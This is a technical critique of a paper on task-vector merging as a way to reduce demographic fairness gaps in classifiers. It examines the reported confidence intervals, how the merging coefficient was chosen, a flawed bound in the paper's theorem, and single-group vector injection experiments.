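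For the comparison with merging, they used λ = 0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race. The gaps were smaller than under joint fine-tuning for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight race groups. The total, eight of fifteen, is about what chance would give. In the caption to their main figure, they appropriately claim only that task addition did not consistently make outcomes less fair than LoRA or joint fine-tuning, with some groups improving and others declining slightly. In their slides, however, they claim that task addition was "consistently reducing bias" in the same gender comparison.

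The headline figures are 95% intervals.

| LLaMA2-7B, D-Lab | Accuracy | Worst DPD | Worst EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, joint | 0.7914–0.8491 | 0.0621–0.1125 | 0.0000–0.1794 |
| Gender, LoRA | 0.8031–0.8823 | 0.0535–0.0596 | 0.0105–0.0906 |
| Gender, task addition | 0.8031–0.8823 | 0.0259–0.0943 | 0.0000–0.0858 |
| Race, joint | 0.7901–0.9039 | 0.0000–0.0345 | 0.0000–0.0730 |
| Race, LoRA | 0.7599–0.9143 | 0.0000–0.0459 | 0.0000–0.1087 |
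| Race, task addition | 0.7972–0.8724 | 0.0000–0.0265 | 0.0000–0.1308 |

Every interval for task addition overlaps the corresponding interval for joint fine-tuning. The two methods could still differ, and a paired comparison of how both models treat the same test texts might have found a difference that these intervals don't show. Only LoRA has an interval entirely below that of joint fine-tuning, and only on gender DPD. For race, the upper limit of the worst EOD is higher with task addition (0.13) than with joint fine-tuning (0.07).

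LoRA and task addition have the same gender accuracy interval to four decimal places, which makes the table hard to rely on. The match could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely, and an error would weaken the evidence that merging preserves accuracy on this dataset.

The worst-case figures for gender also don't match the slides, where the joint model's largest DPD is 0.126 and its largest EOD is 0.219, both for "other". Both exceed the table's upper limits of 0.1125 and 0.1794. Leaving out "other" would reconcile the numbers, since the largest gaps among the remaining groups are 0.088 and 0.147. The researchers excluded that group from their injection experiment, but they don't mention doing so here.

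The race gaps are surprisingly small. With a fifth of the data held out, the test set has roughly 28 texts about Pacific Islanders and 31 about Native Americans. If a classifier flagged 30% of texts about every group in the long run, its flagging rate in samples this small would have a standard error of eight or nine percentage points, so the largest gap among eight groups should usually be well above that. Yet the upper end of the interval for the joint model's worst DPD is 3.45 points. This could be because the calculation left out the small groups, or because the classifier flags nearly all or nearly none of the texts.

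### Toxic comments: large reductions on one model, losses on another

Civil Comments provides the strongest results for merging.

| Civil Comments | Accuracy | Worst DPD | Worst EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, gender, joint | 0.9457–0.9476 | 0.0887–0.1101 | 0.6157–0.6433 |
| DistilBERT, gender, LoRA | 0.9447–0.9453 | 0.0735–0.0812 | 0.5024–0.5084 |
| DistilBERT, gender, task addition | 0.9395 | 0.0454 | 0.3358 |
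| DistilBERT, race, joint | 0.9467–0.9473 | 0.0987–0.0995 | 0.2568–0.3544 |
| DistilBERT, race, LoRA | 0.9446–0.9453 | 0.1360–0.1425 | 0.4649–0.4895 |
| DistilBERT, race, task addition | 0.9362 | 0.0580 | 0.1289 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender, joint | 0.884–0.886 | 0.093–0.119 | 0.060–0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender, LoRA | 0.774–0.790 | 0.210–0.251 | 0.232–0.362 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gender, task addition | 0.810–0.820 | 0.100–0.103 | 0.130–0.143 |

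Compared with joint fine-tuning, task addition on DistilBERT reduced the worst DPD by 54% for gender and 41% for race, measured from the midpoints of the intervals. The worst EOD fell by 47% and 58%, respectively, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

When a model is already right 95% of the time, losing a point of accuracy substantially increases its mistakes. The merged models made about 13% more mistakes on the gender data and 20% more on the race data. If they missed more toxic comments in every group, the EOD could have narrowed through levelling down, with little loss of overall accuracy. Checking this would require each group's true-positive rate, which the tables do not include.

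The table gives intervals for the baselines but only single figures for the merged DistilBERT models, so readers can't tell how much the merged results would vary with another test sample or training run. This is a serious omission for a worst-case gap, which may depend on a few comments about one small group.

The two baselines give a rough idea of how unstable the measure is. LoRA's worst EOD is 12 points lower than joint fine-tuning's for gender but 17 points higher for race. LoRA isn't designed to alter fairness, so changing the training method can by itself produce differences of this size. Task addition improves on joint fine-tuning by 18 points for race, about the same as LoRA's 17-point difference, and by a more impressive 29 points for gender.

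The intervals for the baselines have a different problem, which is that they seem too narrow. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues say they come from a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new test sets at random from the original one and recalculates each measure every time. For race, the interval for the joint model's worst DPD runs from 0.0987 to 0.0995, less than a tenth of a percentage point. At anything like the reported error rate, a bootstrap would need hundreds of thousands of test comments about a single group to produce an interval that narrow.

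On LLaMA2, many of the intervals start at exactly zero, but a worst-case gap is zero only if every group has the same rate, which would almost never happen in a random sample. Both oddities suggest that some of the intervals come from a formula applied to the spread between training runs, with negative values cut off at zero. If so, they measure a different kind of uncertainty from the one described, and three runs are too few to measure it well.

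The results for Qwen give a developer no reason to choose merging over joint fine-tuning. The merged model's accuracy was seven points lower, its worst DPD was about the same, and its worst EOD was nearly twice as high, at about 0.14 compared with 0.07. The researchers acknowledge this in their notes to the table, though they emphasise the comparison with LoRA, where merging cut both gaps by more than half and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. But LoRA had done badly on this model, with accuracy more than ten points below joint fine-tuning.

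### Faces: narrower gaps, and far more mistakes

UTKFace is the clearest case of a trade.

| ViT-Base, UTKFace | Accuracy | Worst DPD | Worst EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, joint | 0.8463–0.8599 | 0.3374–0.3881 | 0.1815–0.2693 |
| Race, LoRA | 0.6389–0.6572 | 0.2298–0.2789 | 0.1670–0.2238 |
| Race, task addition | 0.7227–0.7384 | 0.2390–0.2924 | 0.1700–0.2337 |
| Gender, joint | 0.8466–0.8600 | 0.2513–0.2872 | 0.1446–0.1935 |
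| Gender, task addition | 0.7227–0.7384 | 0.1692–0.2080 | 0.0931–0.1379 |

LoRA's accuracy interval is the same for gender as for race. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues describe LoRA's gender gaps only in words, reporting that its DPD was slightly lower and its EOD worse than with joint fine-tuning.

Task addition produced a model about 12 points less accurate than the joint model. Out of 1,000 photographs, the merged model would misclassify about 269, compared with about 147 for the joint model. Since overall accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, accuracy must have fallen by at least that much for at least one group.

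The worst DPD fell by 27% for race and 30% for gender, but the drop in accuracy could by itself account for reductions of this size. For groups with the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the DPD is proportional to the difference between those two rates. If a classifier also makes mistakes equally often on older and younger people, that difference equals 2 × accuracy − 1. It falls from 0.71 to 0.46 when accuracy drops from 0.853 to 0.731, which would shrink the DPD by 35%. The actual error rates don't fit these assumptions exactly, as the EODs in the table show, but the calculation suggests that the DPD fell largely because the merged model became worse at telling older faces from younger ones.

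The EOD results are better evidence, at least for gender. The worst gender gap fell by about a third, and the intervals do not overlap. The worst race gap fell by only about a tenth, and the intervals overlap heavily, yet the researchers describe the merged model's race gaps as far below those of joint fine-tuning.

They present task addition here as a compromise between accurate joint fine-tuning and fairer LoRA. That case depends on a very weak LoRA baseline, which answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 65% of the time. Ding and colleagues required comparable accuracy for a fair comparison, because a difference in accuracy can itself change the fairness measures. They found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on all their tasks, though some needed a higher rank. With a higher rank or more training, the LoRA baseline here might have come close to joint fine-tuning in accuracy, and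 its gaps might have changed too.

The two rows for task addition also have identical accuracy intervals, 0.7227 to 0.7384. Identical intervals are unsurprising for the two baselines, because the pool of photographs is the same for both attributes and one jointly trained model can serve for both. But the merged race model adds five vectors, and the merged gender model adds two vectors trained on other subsets, so the two models would hardly ever agree to four decimal places at both ends of an interval. Either one interval is a copy of the other, or a single merged model supplied both rows. If it was a single model, only one row tests merging by the attribute in its label.

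Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also do not specify whether the vectors they merged for UTKFace and Civil Comments came from full fine-tuning or LoRA. They mention using both for the group-specific models on these datasets, whereas for LLaMA2 they state that they fully fine-tuned a copy for each group. The length of a vector can depend on the training method, so the same λ could change the model by a different amount under each method.

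### The coefficient depends on the rule for choosing it

Whether merging narrows the gaps without much loss of accuracy depends on the choice of λ, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues give differing accounts of how they chose it. In their general description of the method, they write that they searched for λ on a held-out validation set, using an objective that combined accuracy with fairness. For the LLaMA2 experiments, they report tuning it on the training data, and according to the main figure's caption, 0.8 and 0.5 gave the best training accuracy. For Civil Comments and UTKFace, they chose the λ with the highest overall accuracy on a validation set.

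On the D-Lab data, these rules could lead to quite different models. Accuracy in the published curves peaks at about 0.2, so a developer who maximised accuracy on held-out data would probably choose a value near there, where the gaps are larger. Choosing by training accuracy leads to higher values, presumably because adding more of each vector fits the training texts more closely. In this experiment, the gaps happened to be narrower at those higher values, so a developer who followed the usual advice to ignore training accuracy would have missed much of the fairness benefit.

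If the researchers also chose λ partly for fairness, the chosen model could look fairer than it is. With eleven candidates and gaps measured on a few dozen texts per group, one will look fairest by chance even if all eleven are equally fair. Measuring the gaps on a test set that wasn't used to choose λ removes this bias. The baselines would also need a comparable search. The general description mentions tuning "regularization weights" for them by the same procedure, but the experimental details list a single weight decay, 0.001, for the D-Lab models.

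The paper and the slides by Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also differ in the number of runs and the range of the sweep. The paper has three seeds and values of λ from 0 to 1. The slides list five runs and a sweep from 0.1 to 1.2, although the horizontal axis of the plots below that text runs from 0 to 1. These discrepancies may be left over from other drafts, but the number of runs matters for the error bars because a standard error from three runs is much less reliable than one from five.

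### A stronger claim in the later version

The first version, from May 2025, covered only LLaMA2-7B and the D-Lab data. In the abstract for a NeurIPS workshop that year, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues said they were investigating control over fairness. When discussing the injection results in the first version, they warned that simply adding vectors was not guaranteed to help and that more targeted methods were probably necessary.

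For ICLR 2026, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added the experiments on Civil Comments and UTKFace, the intervals and a theorem. The abstract in the conference listing replaces the workshop abstract's question with a finding that merging is "a practical mechanism for steering fairness outcomes". The revised paper's abstract keeps that phrase but limits the study's scope to yes-or-no classification of text and images.

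After the Civil Comments results, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues write that task addition typically keeps accuracy within about one percentage point while materially reducing the worst-case gaps. Among the three models in the added experiments, only DistilBERT supports this claim, and its support is tentative because the results lack intervals. Qwen does not support it when compared with joint fine-tuning, and on UTKFace the gaps narrowed but accuracy fell sharply.

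The advice about λ is also inconsistent. The 2025 version credited "low to moderate" coefficients with reducing bias against minority groups, but its appendix reported higher gaps at 0.2, and the gender comparison used 0.8.

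## Can theory predict which coefficient is fairest?

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added a theorem for ICLR that puts an upper limit on both fairness gaps, but its proof confuses the average of the task vectors with their sum. As stated, the limit is smallest when every coefficient equals 1. If that were correct, a developer would have a reason to try values near 1 before measuring anything. With the mistake corrected, the limit is smallest when every coefficient equals 1/G, where G is the number of groups. For seven groups that is about 0.14, close to where the experiments found larger gaps.

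### The two bounds and their assumptions

Both limits depend on one quantity:

U = 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| ‖Δθ_g‖

Here ‖Δθ_g‖ is the length of group g's task vector, and L measures how sensitive the classifier's scores are to its weights. The theorem then limits the two gaps of the merged model:

DPD ≤ U

EOD ≤ EOD(θ̄) + 4√((B₀ + B₁)U)

Here θ̄ is a "balanced" model that treats every group's vector alike. B₀ and B₁ measure how many harmless and hateful comments score close to the threshold. The theorem has five assumptions.

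- Scores are smooth and calibrated. Moving the weights by a distance d changes no comment's score by more than L × d, and each group's average score equals the share of its comments that the classifier flags.
- Training is equal. Every group's vector comes from the same learning rate and schedule.
- The total is fixed. The coefficients add up to G.
- The data match. The groups' data have the same distribution apart from the group label.
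- Close calls are rare. For small γ, the share of a group's comments with true label y that score within γ of the threshold is at most B_y × γ, both for the balanced model and for models near it.

The DPD proof starts at the balanced model, which has a DPD of zero because the data match. If the merged model is at distance d from it, each score differs between the two models by at most Ld, and so does each group's average score. At worst, one group's average rises by Ld and another's falls by Ld, a difference of 2Ld. Calibration turns average scores into flagging rates, so the DPD is at most 2Ld. The difference between the two models is Σ (λ_g − 1)Δθ_g, so d is at most Σ |λ_g − 1| ‖Δθ_g‖ by the triangle inequality.

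The EOD proof has to deal with flags, which jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width γ just below the threshold. When the weights move by d, the ramp's value changes by at most Ld/γ. The ramp and the real flag disagree only on comments within γ of the threshold, and the close-calls assumption limits how many of those there are. Adding up these errors for two groups and both models gives

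2Ld/γ + 4(B₀ + B₁)γ

Widening the ramp shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The best width is γ = √(Ld / (2(B₀ + B₁))), which gives a bound of 4√(2Ld(B₀ + B₁)). Since 2Ld is at most U, the stated bound follows.

### A case with two groups

Suppose L is 0.01, group A's vector has length 3, and group B's has length 1. Let B₀ and B₁ both be 0.5, which means at most 0.5% of comments with either label score within 0.01 of the threshold.

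| Coefficients for A and B | U, the limit on DPD | Amount added to the EOD limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.016 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.080 | 1.13 |

In the second row, both coefficients changed by 0.2, but A's longer vector contributes 0.012 of the 0.016 and B's contributes 0.004. The DPD limit is informative here because it keeps the gap below two percentage points. The EOD limit is nearly useless because the same small change could add 51 points. In the last row, the EOD limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible EOD.

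The square root causes this, but the proof works without it. If no score moves by more than Ld, a comment's flag can change only if its score was already within Ld of the threshold. The close-calls assumption limits how common such comments are, so the EOD rises by at most 2BLd, where B is the larger of B₀ and B₁. For coefficients of 0.8 and 1.2, this bound is 0.008 instead of 0.51.

Readers cannot do this calculation for the real models because Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues do not report L, B₀, B₁ or the lengths of the vectors.

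### The average and the sum

The problems from here on are not ones that the paper raises. They come from checking its proofs line by line.

The appendix defines the balanced model as the base model plus the average of the vectors:

θ̄ = θ₀ + (1/G) Σ Δθ_g

Subtracting this from the merged model θ₀ + Σ λ_g Δθ_g leaves Σ (λ_g − 1/G)Δθ_g. The proof has (λ_g − 1) in place of (λ_g − 1/G), which would be right only if θ̄ contained the full sum. The corrected quantity is

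U = 2L Σ |λ_g − 1/G| ‖Δθ_g‖

and it is zero when every coefficient is 1/G. For seven groups and a common coefficient, the two versions rank the candidates in nearly opposite orders. The table gives each limit as a multiple of 2L Σ ‖Δθ_g‖.

| Common coefficient | Published limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
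| 1 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

In the published formula, the limit at a coefficient of 0.8 is a quarter of the limit at 0.2. After the correction, it is more than eleven times the limit at 0.2. The published formula seemed to explain why the gaps shrank at higher coefficients in the experiments, but the corrected one does not. The measurements are still consistent with the corrected formula, because a gap can be small even where its limit is large.

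There are two other ways to repair the algebra. One is to redefine the balanced model as the base model plus the full sum, which makes the subtraction correct and keeps the minimum at 1. The proof must then assume that the full-sum model has zero DPD, and there is no particular reason to think it does. The other is to multiply the merged model's sum by 1/G, so that coefficients of 1 give the plain average. This may be what was intended, because it would also explain why the coefficients must add up to G. But the experiments don't use this factor, so a coefficient of 1 in that notation corresponds to λ = 1/G in the experiments. In each version, the "fairest" coefficient is the one that produces the model the proof assumed to be fair.

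### Assumptions that exclude the experiment

When every subgroup has the same coefficient λ, the coefficients add up to Gλ. The fixed-total assumption requires this sum to equal G, so λ must be 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any other value in the sweep from 0 to 1, including the 0.8 and 0.5 that Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues used in their main comparison. It doesn't cover the balanced model either, because those coefficients add up to 1. Neither proof uses the assumption, so both would still hold without it.

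The matching-data assumption is a more serious problem. A classifier's only input is the text, so if texts about women and texts about men had the same distribution, any classifier would flag the same share of each and have the same error rates on each. The DPD and the EOD would be zero for every model, whatever its coefficients, and an upper limit on them would be useless to a developer. Hate speech data can't satisfy the assumption anyway, because texts about women and about men use different words.

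The assumption may be weaker, since the paper's phrase, "the same conditional distribution", doesn't specify what the distribution is conditional on. It could mean that hateful comments are alike across groups, and so are harmless ones, but the proportions of each differ. Every model would then have an EOD of zero, but the balanced model could have a positive DPD, as the perfect classifier did in the earlier worked example (0.20). Or it could mean that the same text would get the same label in every group. Groups could then differ in which texts they attract, and the balanced model could have a positive DPD or EOD. Both weaker readings invalidate the first step of the DPD proof, and the strong reading makes the result trivial.

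The assumptions also interact. If the groups' data match and their training is equal, their task vectors should be nearly identical, differing only through chance in which texts were sampled. If the vectors are identical and their coefficients add up to G, the merged model is the same however G is divided. U does not reflect this, because it adds up the lengths of the changes even when the changes cancel. For two identical vectors, coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5 give the same weights as 1 and 1, yet U is positive for the first pair and zero for the second.

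### A falling limit and a rising gap

In their conference slides, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues go further than the theorem and write that scaling "monotonically controls bias metrics". Even a correct upper bound could not establish this, because the actual gap between groups can rise while the bound on it falls.

Suppose the published bound is correct and, with a common coefficient, equals 0.6 × (1 − λ). Suppose also that the base model scores every comment at 0, so it flags nobody. At λ = 0, the DPD is then zero and the bound is 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the model has learned something about hate speech and flags 38% of the comments about group A and 16% of those about group B, as in the earlier example. The DPD has risen to 0.22, while the bound has fallen to 0.3. At λ = 1, both are zero. The DPD is within the bound at all three values of λ, but it rises before it falls, so a developer who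 increased λ from 0 to 0.5 to improve fairness would make the gap worse.

A proof that the gaps shrink steadily as the coefficient rises would have to compare the gaps at different coefficients, but the published argument compares each merged model only with θ̄.

At λ = 1, the published bound requires the DPD to be exactly zero. The lowest average that Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues plot for the gender data is roughly 0.04. Test groups of about a dozen texts would produce an apparent gap of that size even if the true gap were zero, so this is a weak test of the theorem and does not confirm it.

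### What survives

A more modest result remains once the balanced model loses its special status. For any two models that are close enough in weight space,

difference in DPD ≤ 2BL × (distance between the models)

and the same holds for the EOD. This needs smooth scores and few close calls. It does not need calibration, matching data or a fixed total. Small moves in weight space therefore change the gaps only a little, and longer vectors allow larger changes, because each step in λ carries the model further.

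*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves a careful version of this in order to limit how much fairness can suffer when a developer adds random noise to a model's weights to protect the privacy of people in the training data. It measures confidence by the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A prediction can change only if the model moves far enough to overturn its margin. The bound for a group therefore depends on the group's average of L/|margin|, with a separate L for each example. The bound is tighter for a group whose comments the model classifies confidently than for one with many borderline comments. The limits in the theorem on merging differ between groups only through the lengths of their vectors.

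Mangold and colleagues point out that the result applies in both directions, so a small change to a model can't make it much less fair or much fairer. If 2BL were 0.02, for example, a model with a DPD of 0.10 would have to move at least 5 units to reach zero, and a move of the same size could instead raise its DPD to 0.20. They stress that they bound only the difference in fairness between two models and do not guarantee that either is fair.

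The limits can be tight enough to use. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per feature, Mangold and colleagues calculated that with 99% probability the added noise would change the fairness measures by at most 0.105 on a set of celebrity photographs (39 features, about 182,000 training examples) and 0.0026 on census data (10 features, about 1.5 million examples). LLaMA2-7B has far more weights than either classifier, and the D-Lab data has far fewer examples. Their proof also covers deep networks if the gradients stay bounded, but an L large enough to cover every direction in which such a network can move might make the limit exceed 1.

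When merging, unlike in the privacy setting, the developer knows both sets of weights and can calculate the distance between them exactly. The developer can also measure the gaps directly, so a bound would mostly be useful for untested coefficients. If a model at λ = 0.5 had acceptable gaps, a tight bound could show that every model between 0.45 and 0.55 did too.

### What a useful theorem would have to assume

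A theorem that predicts coefficients does exist for accuracy. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* analyses a transformer with a single layer, in which every input is a list of tokens and each task has its own telltale pattern. An input is positive if the pattern appears more often than its opposite, and all other tokens are irrelevant. The overlap between two tasks' patterns, α, runs from −1 (contradictory) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the first task's vector goes in at full strength and the second is multiplied by λ, the merged model does well on both tasks when α is zero or more and

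λ ≥ 1 − α + β

where β is a small constant. The more the tasks overlap, the less of the second vector the model needs. Larger values of λ also add a little error on the first task, up to λβ. For contradictory tasks, no λ works.

The experimental test of this used a full-size vision transformer and handwritten digits in red or green. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the link between colour and parity differed from task to task. For a pair of tasks with a measured overlap of 0.164, λ must be at least 0.84 plus β under the formula, and the best value found in the search was 1.4. For a pair with an overlap of 0.891, the minimum falls to 0.11 plus β, and the best value found was 0.2. With an overlap of −0.849, the best merged model was 17 points less accurate than the specialised model on one task and 34 points less accurate on the other.

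This theorem can recommend a coefficient because it describes how the tasks differ, whereas the matching-data assumption rules out such differences. Applied to two demographic groups, the theorem would also imply small fairness gaps, because positive and negative inputs are equally common in both tasks and the model makes almost no errors. Real hate-speech classifiers are wrong about a fifth of the time, so their fairness depends on how those errors are distributed between groups, which the theorem does not cover.

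A theorem about real classifiers would need a separate measure of sensitivity for each group. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) includes such measures in a bound for pruning, which shrinks a network by removing weights. The bound on a group's extra loss depends on the gradient and curvature of that group's loss, so the same change to the weights can harm one group more than another. *FairMerging* (2026) also combines the distance moved with measures of sensitivity. However, a bound on loss does not bound DPD or EOD, and Mangold and colleagues note that equal losses do not guarantee fair decisions.

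For decisions, the relevant quantity is what happens at the threshold. When λ increases slightly, a group's flagging rate changes at a rate equal to

(density of the group's scores at the threshold) × (average rate at which those borderline scores move)

The DPD between two groups changes by the difference between their products. In the earlier example where merging lowered every score by 0.05, 10 of group A's 100 comments and 2 of group B's lay within 0.05 above the threshold. The densities are therefore about 2 and 0.4, so each 0.01 drop in scores lowers A's flagging rate by 2 points and B's by 0.4. This shrinks the DPD by 1.6 points, or 8 points over the full 0.05. Unlike an upper bound, this calculation gives the direction of the change. Applying it separately to hateful and harmless comments gives the change in the EOD.

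It holds only for small changes in λ, and a developer would have to estimate both factors from each group's borderline comments. A group with twelve test texts may have one such comment or none. The bounds of Mangold and colleagues have the same problem, because their sampling error includes a term for each group that shrinks with the square root of the group's size. In the D-Lab gender data, that term is about six times as large for "other" as for women.

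## What happens when one group's vector is added to a jointly trained model?

In their injection experiment, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added a single group's vector to a jointly trained model. Two of the four vectors narrowed the average gaps, a third had mixed effects, and the fourth widened the gaps. The joint model was a LLaMA2 classifier already fine-tuned on hate speech about all the gender groups, or all the race groups. They added λ times the vector for men, women, Asian people or Native American people, raising λ from 0, which leaves the joint model unchanged, to 1 in steps of 0.2.

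If a finished classifier treats one group badly, a developer might use injection to repair it, adding that group's vector instead of retraining. This would require the vector to act mainly on the group it came from, and the men's vector did not.

### Which groups counted as worst

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues chose vectors from the "worst-performing" groups. They averaged each group's DPD and EOD under joint fine-tuning and, for each attribute, chose two groups with poor scores. They left out "other" because it isn't a specific group. They also drew on the results of Ding and colleagues, which they considered consistent with their own.

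"Worst-performing" therefore means having large gaps, not low accuracy. In the joint model, "other" has both the highest accuracy of the seven gender groups (0.855) and the worst average of DPD and EOD (0.173). Based on the per-group figures in the conference slides, that average is 0.111 for trans women, 0.109 for women and 0.107 for men. With "other" excluded, the stated rule would have selected trans women instead of men. But these differences are far too small to rank groups reliably, especially with only about 30 test texts on trans women. Ranking by lowest accuracy would have selected the pair the researchers used, women (0.757) and men (0.811).

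The scores for men and women are also closely linked. If each group's gap is measured against everyone else, texts about women make up 75% of the comparison group for men, and texts about men make up 55% of the comparison group for women. A single difference between these two groups can therefore give both a large gap.

The choice of the Asian group is harder to understand. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues write in their discussion of the race results that this group consistently has the highest accuracy and the lowest DPD and EOD. A worst performer could have high accuracy if its gaps were large, but it could not have the lowest gaps. The researchers may have been describing only the models after injection, or may have chosen the group based on the earlier study. If the group's gaps were already the smallest, adding its vector did not test whether the method helps a badly served group.

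### The men's vector

The slides give results for each gender group after injection of the men's vector. In the table, the averages count all seven groups equally.

| λ | Average accuracy | Average DPD | Average EOD | EOD, men | EOD, women | EOD, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (joint model) | 0.820 | 0.074 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.219 |
| 0.2 | 0.814 | 0.059 | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
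| 0.4 | 0.836 | 0.054 | 0.095 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.189 |
| 0.6 | 0.808 | 0.044 | 0.082 | 0.117 | 0.138 | 0.121 |
| 0.8 | 0.814 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| 1.0 | 0.847 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.201 |

This is the most favourable of the four cases with detailed figures. Every injected model has smaller average gaps than the joint model. At λ = 1, accuracy is also higher than in the joint model for all seven groups. At λ = 0.8, where the average gaps are smallest, accuracy is lower than in the joint model for five of the seven groups, so some of the narrowing could be levelling down.

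Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues describe a "clear monotonic decrease" in both gaps as λ increases. But the averages from their slides fall only until λ = 0.8 and then rise, and the EOD returns almost to its level at λ = 0.4.

Accuracy rises and falls in a way that is difficult to attribute to λ. It rises for all seven groups between λ = 0.2 and 0.4, falls for all seven between 0.4 and 0.6, and rises for all seven between 0.8 and 1. For women, the largest group, accuracy is 0.734, 0.767, 0.724, 0.738 and 0.766 at λ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Neighbouring models should behave similarly, because the six models are evenly spaced along a straight line in weight space. A plausible explanation is that some rows come from different training runs or test splits, in which case part of the difference between rows is unrelated to the vector.

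The trend in DPD may still be real. The rows for λ = 0.4 and 1 resemble each other, as do those for 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The average DPD falls as λ increases in both sets. The EOD also falls in the second set but hardly changes between 0.4 and 1.

### Most of the change was in other groups

Adding the men's vector at λ = 0.8 improved fairness only slightly for men, whose DPD fell from 0.084 to 0.073 and whose EOD fell from 0.130 to 0.114. Over the same range, the EOD for trans women fell from 0.147 to 0.044, and the EOD for the "other" group fell by more than half.

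Men and women together account for only 8% of the reduction in average DPD at this setting. The remaining 92% comes from the five smallest groups, which contain 19% of the texts. These groups have so few test texts that a few changed predictions can produce much of the apparent gain. At λ = 1, men and women account for 42% of the reduction, so which groups benefit also depends on the coefficient.

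Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues report higher accuracy for trans women after adding the women's vector, but the gaps for men tended to widen as λ increased. The effect on the averages is unclear. In the caption to the plots, they write that a larger λ reduced both DPD and EOD, but in the appendix they describe the improvements as minor and inconsistent across the measures.

The better accuracy for trans women could be helpful interference, with the model applying what it learned from texts about women to similar texts. A simpler possible cause is overlap in the training data. The D-Lab data marks each target group in a separate column, so one text can target both women and trans women. If the women's training data included such texts, the women's vector was partly trained on texts about trans women. Repeating the injection without the overlapping texts would show whether they caused the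 improvement.

The gap for men may have widened even if the classifier treated texts about men the same as before. Suppose it flags 30% of texts about men and 36% of all other texts, a DPD of 0.06. If adding the women's vector raises the flagging rate for texts about women by four percentage points and changes nothing else, the rate for all texts not about men rises by three points, because three quarters of them are about women. The DPD for men becomes 0.09. To tell whether men were actually harmed, a developer would need the flagging rate and error rates for texts about men at each λ.

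The race vectors also produced opposite results. The Asian vector steadily lowered the average DPD and EOD while accuracy stayed competitive. The Native American vector raised both gaps but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the harm.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless call the group vectors "subgroup-targeted" knobs. Their more cautious conclusion in the appendix fits the evidence better. There they write that injecting vectors from the worst-performing groups "does not consistently reduce disparities" and can amplify them. Increasing a group's λ does not reliably improve outcomes for that group, though a developer could still search among candidate models by trying every vector on validation data and keeping one that helps.

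### Vector length does not explain the direction

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues say such varied effects are expected, because the theorem makes a model's sensitivity to λ depend on the length of the vector. The actual lengths are not available, but the amount of training gives a rough idea of them. If training for women took about 410 steps, as estimated earlier, it took about 160 for men, 60 for Asian people and 30 for Native American people.

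If a vector's length increases with the number of training steps, the women's vector is the longest and the Native American vector is the shortest. Adding the women's vector had small, mixed effects on the averages, while adding the Native American vector widened the gaps. Length also doesn't determine whether a vector widens or narrows the gaps, though it can help explain why one vector changes the model more than another.

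The researchers could run a first test on existing models by plotting each result against λ multiplied by the vector's length, which is the distance the model has moved. If the curves still go in opposite directions at the same distance, the direction of the vectors must matter. Alternatively, they could rescale all four vectors to a common length before adding them to the model. Plain rescaling can weaken a vector's effect. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, 2026) instead adjusts length through distillation (training one model to imitate another's outputs) to preserve the vector's task-specific knowledge.

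### Counting one group's texts twice

If merging approximates multitask learning, as Zhou and colleagues argue, then adding one group's vector to a jointly trained model at λ = 1 is roughly the same as joint training with that group's texts counted twice.

| Vector | Texts | Share of the joint training data | Share if counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,057 | 58% | 73% |
| Men | 817 | 23% | 37% |
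| Asian | 311 | 9% | 17% |
| Native American | 153 | 5% | 9% |

The two-weight example from earlier shows how adding one group's vector to a jointly trained model can go wrong. Group A's best point and its vector are both (1, 0). Group B's best point is (0.6, 0.8), and joint training on both groups ends at (0.8, 0.4).

| λ for A's vector | Weights | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
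| 0.2 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Adding group A's vector with a small coefficient λ helps A slightly and harms group B. Above λ = 0.4, A also does worse than it did before the addition, even though the vector came from A's data. Joint training had already moved the weights most of the way in that direction, and adding the vector moves them that way again.

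With the men's vector, every group's accuracy in the real model was higher at λ = 1, which does not fit this pattern. Perhaps the joint model had not finished learning the task. If joint training in the example had stopped halfway, at (0.4, 0.2), adding A's vector with λ = 0.2 would lower A's loss from 0.20 to 0.10 and B's from 0.20 to 0.18. Both groups would gain because the model was undertrained, and B's vector would help too.

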